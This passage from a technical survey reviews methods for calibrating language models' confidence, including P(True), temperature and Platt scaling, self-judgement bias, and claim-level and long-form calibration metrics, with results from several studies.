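CALM reduced the average from 0.085 to 0.067, and Jin and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall. Almost all of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, and Mistral's multiple-choice results with CALM had varied a lot between runs. The other training methods made the average worse. Calibration-aware fine-tuning raised it to 0.111, even with the best setting for each model, and label smoothing raised it to 0.646. For Vicuna, label smoothing gave a Sem-ECE of 1.000, which is possible only if every answer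 was wrong and had a confidence of 1.

This comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so we can't tell whether CALM would beat fitting a single temperature on PopQA, which would take far less compute.

### Is the harm from tuning overestimated?

Post-trained models look very overconfident when we read the probabilities of their answer letters. Wang and Holmes give a reason to doubt measurements that depend on exact text. A model that always writes longer replies than the reference answers is miscalibrated about the wording of answers, even if it is well calibrated about their subject. They note that instruction tuning can make replies longer, so some of the apparent harm to calibration could be a change of style.

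The results for PaLM support this only in part. On ambiguous questions, ECE based on text probability was 0.040 higher for the instruction-tuned version, while ECE based on repetition was only 0.017 higher. On Natural Questions, however, ECE based on text probability fell from 0.141 to 0.098 after instruction tuning, while ECE based on repetition rose from 0.103 to 0.137.

Results for the four models that Jin and colleagues tested are also mixed. Mistral's ECE was 0.335 on answer letters but only 0.074 on the meanings of free-form answers, so the first figure would be a very poor guide to how far to trust its answers to trivia questions. Vicuna's ECE was higher on free-form answers than on answer letters. The questions differ in subject and difficulty as well as format, so these gaps don't show the effect of the measure alone.

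Nakkiran and colleagues provide a better test because they compare base and post-trained models on the same questions and ignore wording. Many post-trained models, including the DPO version of Mistral 7B, were still overconfident about the meaning of their answers. Measurements of exact text may exaggerate how much post-training harms calibration, but a change of style can't explain all of the harm.

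## Judging a single answer or claim as true or false

We can show the model one written answer and ask whether it is true, instead of sampling many answers and grouping them. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends where the model would write its choice. We then renormalise the probabilities of the two letters, as for any multiple-choice question, and use the probability of A as the confidence in the answer. Kadavath and colleagues call this number P(True).

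The label set now has two members, true and false, whatever the question. The calculation no longer uses the probability of writing the answer, so a long answer isn't penalised for its length. P(True) also works when many answers are valid. A model asked for an even number might write "4" only a fifth of the time, but "4" is correct, so its P(True) can be close to 1. The same is true of "6", so the P(True) values for different answers don't have to add up to 1.

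### P(True) on a model's own samples

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model was well calibrated on true-or-false questions when the proposed answers came from existing tests. They then had their models judge answers the models had sampled themselves at a temperature of 1. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage (Lambada), school maths problems with written solutions (GSM8K), and short Python programs (HumanEval).

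When the prompt contained six general examples but none from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Typical values were close to 0.5, and in arithmetic almost every sample scored above 0.5, right or wrong. With 20 judged examples from the same task, calibration was much better but AUROC changed less, so the examples seem to have corrected the level of P(True) more than its ranking of answers. One possible reason is that "True" was always option A, so a preference for that letter would raise every score. The model can also learn from the examples how often proposed answers are right.

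Showing the model five of its samples before it judged one of them helped further. In one example, the model is asked who the third US president was and has to judge the answer "James Monroe" after seeing the samples James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. Seeing the samples lets the model use an answer's repetition as evidence that it is correct. The gain was large on the three tasks with short answers and smaller on maths solutions and code, perhaps because two correct programs can look different. Using both the 20 examples and the five samples gave the lowest Brier score on every task.

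The smaller models' calibration curves are less impressive than they look. These models got nearly every maths and code problem wrong, so they could be well calibrated on those tasks just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before seeing any proposed answer. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on Lambada, where the predicted probabilities were also far too low. Training on four tasks, including Lambada, raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.853. A model trained to predict its own correctness on one task may therefore need labelled examples from another task to do so well there.

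### Temperature scaling for one confidence

P(True) is the output of a two-class classifier, so ECE and temperature scaling apply to it directly. For a confidence s, temperature scaling becomes

s_T = sigmoid((1/T) × log(s / (1 − s)))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.67. The formula works for any single confidence, including a number that the model states in words, and we fit T on answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

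No positive T can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, and a confidence of exactly 0.5 never changes. This limit matters more here than with four options. If a model gives answers a confidence of 0.90 and only 30% are right, even an infinite temperature lowers the confidence only to 0.50, which is still 20 points too high. Platt scaling can correct this with its offset, since subtracting 3.04 from the log-odds lowers 0.90 to 0.30.

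Temperature scaling keeps the order of the answers, and hence AUROC, the same, because a larger s always gives a larger s_T. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, show what this means for a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough. They gave medical exam questions to a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and looked for a confidence threshold above which 75% of its answers were right. No threshold worked, because even among answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, only 66.6% were right. Scaling with the fitted temperature of about 47.9 lowered the top confidence to 0.62, but the same answers were at the top, so still only 66.6% of them were right.

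The size of that temperature is a poor measure of how overconfident the model was. The formula leaves a confidence of exactly 1 unchanged, so the calculation must have capped confidences just below 1. A top value of 0.62 after scaling implies a cap about one ten-billionth below 1. With a cap of 0.999, a temperature of about 14 would have had the same effect.

They also compared three rewards for training the model on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The first reward depended only on correctness. The second also penalised the squared error of the stated confidence. The third gave more credit for a right answer, and a larger penalty for a wrong one, the higher its confidence ranked in the batch. The table includes the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC, lower is better), which is the average error rate as we accept more answers, starting with the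 most confident.

| Reward | ECE | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Confidence ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The model with the lowest ECE was not the best at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling could probably remove much of the third model's ECE without changing its ranking, but it can't improve the second model's ranking. It therefore makes sense to train for ranking and rescale afterwards when a system must decide which answers to accept.

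The medical test of these models is weaker evidence because they accepted so few of their answers. At the chosen thresholds, the model trained on squared error accepted its answers to 1.4% of the 1,273 test questions, and 72.2% of those were right, which works out to 13 out of 18. The model trained on ranking accepted 3.0%, and 78.9% of those were right, or 30 out of 38.

### Does a model judge its own answers too leniently?

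P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it depends on who appears to have written the answer. They put the same answer in either a user message or an assistant message and asked the model whether it was correct. The table shows how much higher P(True) and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant message. The first four rows are averages over six open-weight models.

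| Questions | Rise in P(True), percentage points | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with options | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 0.063 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 0.071 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 0.077 |

The effect was larger when the models described their confidence in words such as "high" or "somewhat low", except on GSM8K. On MMLU with options, average confidence rose by 26.8 points in this format. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own message as evidence for the answer, since it would have written something else if its confidence in the answer had been low.

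In the main MMLU test, however, the model often wouldn't have given the answer attributed to it. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so three quarters of the "own" answers were wrong. Raising confidence across all these answers is likely to raise ECE. A model's real answers are right far more often, so the same increase would probably harm calibration less. The version without options is closer to normal use, and its effect on P(True) was about half as large.

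The remedy is to start a new prompt after the model answers, present the answer as the user's, and ask whether it is correct. This requires no training or labelled data. In the paper's earlier comparison on MMLU, the post-trained models' P(True) had an average ECE of 0.29 in the chat format, against 0.10 for the base models. If the prompts in that comparison also presented the answers as the model's own, as seems likely, the remedy reduces ECE from 0.29 to about 0.19, which closes roughly half of the gap with the base models.

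Some overconfidence clearly remains. Only one of a question's four options is correct, so the confidences for them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers, and still between 135% and 243% for the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

Changing the apparent author of an answer also can't correct what a model has learned wrongly. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably accept "Sydney" from anyone. Kadavath and colleagues saw a related effect in base models, which have no chat format. Samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than samples from larger ones. A more capable model's mistakes are more plausible, and a judge with the same knowledge is likely to share them.

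### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography may contain 20 statements, some true and some false, so a single P(True) for the whole text isn't very useful. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) that an overall confidence of 0.7 doesn't show which sentence to check. The usual solution is to have a language model rewrite the answer as a list of short claims. "She was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". Replacing "she" with the name lets someone check each claim without the rest of the text.

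Each claim then gets its own confidence, which could be P(True), and its own verdict. We can pool the claims from many answers, compute ECE and fit a temperature as before. The verdicts usually come from another model, which can make mistakes. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4o labelled the claims from 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as cities, films and inventions.

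Claims from the same answer are not independent. Suppose an answer contains four claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9. If their errors are independent, all four are right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. But if the errors come from confusing two people with the same name, the claims may all be right or wrong together, in which case the whole answer is right 90% of the time. ECE over claims is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how reliable the whole answer is.

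Dependence also makes ECE estimates less precise than they would be with the same number of independent claims. If 500 biographies contain 20 claims each and the correlation between verdicts in the same biography is 0.2, the 10,000 claims give an estimate of average accuracy about as precise as one from 10,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 2,100 independent claims.

ECE weights all claims equally, even though some matter more than others. Suppose a medical answer contains a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.90 that is right only half the time, plus 19 background facts with a confidence of 0.99 that are right 99% of the time. Over many such answers, the ECE is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. This looks excellent, but the confidence in the diagnosis, which matters most to the patient, is 0.40 too high.

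Counting claims equally also rewards a model for padding its answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, guard against this when they train a model to write accurate claims. They require the claims to be relevant, because the model could otherwise earn rewards with true but irrelevant statements. They also subtract 0.6 for every claim, so a correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct.

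### Readers' forecasts and partial credit

Two papers from 2024 avoid simply counting true and false claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading the model's text. The reader answers a related question by giving a probability to each possible answer, and the text is calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are. The possible answers restore a label set, and the question determines which claims matter. But the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

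Llama 2 7B was trained in two steps. It first learned from summaries of many sampled paragraphs, where the confidence expressed in each claim depended on how often the claim appeared in those paragraphs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded paragraphs that led a simulated reader to give the correct answer a high probability, using the logarithm of that probability as the score. Human and simulated readers both made better-calibrated forecasts from the resulting model's text than from the text of a model trained only for factual accuracy.

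Band and colleagues also tested claims in biographies of 500 people, a task they had not trained their models for. Their models had lower ECE and higher accuracy than models that expressed no confidence. However, they attribute some of the accuracy to vaguer claims. For example, "He worked in motor racing" is easier to get right than a claim that gives a team and a year, but both count equally.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, instead gave whole answers partial credit. Their model assigns a probability to each possible score, for example 0.2 to a score of 3 out of 5, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. If it is calibrated, half of the answers with a 0.5 probability of scoring 4 do score 4. They compute ECE separately for each score and average the results, weighted by how often each score occurs:

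ECE-M = sum over scores s of P(score = s) × ECE_s

A useless forecast can have a low ECE-M. If real scores are spread evenly from 0 to 5, a model that is always certain of a zero has an ECE-M of only 0.28. In the paper's test on ambiguous factual questions, a method that put its probability on the lowest score got 0.282, slightly better than the 0.290 for asking the model to grade itself repeatedly. Comparing several sampled answers did better, at 0.183. On news summaries, self-grading did better than comparing samples, at 0.152 versus 0.645. ECE-M also doesn't account for the distance between scores, so predicting a 4 for an answer that scores 5 counts as just as wrong as predicting a 0.

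They report that "temperature scaling" improved calibration, but they mean a change in the sampling temperature from 0.2 towards 1.

### Recent results on claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that language models were less well calibrated on individual claims in long answers. In 2026, Abbasli and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.006 for claims from GPT-4o on TriviaQA, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling on whole responses. But the claim method had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and a worse AUROC (0.623 against 0.765), so its confidences were less useful for finding mistakes. The method based those confidences entirely on how often a claim recurred across samples, not on a judgment of whether it was true. Trivia answers are also short, so the experiment barely tests calibration on long text.

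On TruthfulQA, the same method had an ECE of 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to confident false claims, but their other figures suggest underconfidence. The AUROC was 0.370, which means that wrong answers tended to rank above right ones, yet the AURC, an average error rate, was only 0.002. Both figures are possible together only if the verdicts marked almost every answer as correct, in which case the high ECE would mean that the method's confidence was too low.

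Liu and Wang provide a better test of long answers. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each. They train it for accuracy and calibration in separate stages, because a combined reward encouraged high confidence in every claim. To improve calibration, they have another model raise the confidence of the true claims and lower that of the false ones, then use DPO to train the original model to prefer the corrected list.

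| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, varied long answers | 0.162 | 0.136 | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| Biographies | 0.124 | 0.189 | 0.691 | 0.676 |

On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration got worse. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude from other studies that reinforcement learning can reduce but not eliminate models' failure to mark uncertain facts in long text.

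The calibration stage seems to have worked. The earlier stages had raised ECE on biographies to 0.438, and DPO on the corrected lists lowered it to 0.195. Preference training often makes models overconfident, but here the two lists contained the same claims and differed only in confidence, so the model could learn to prefer the better-calibrated one.
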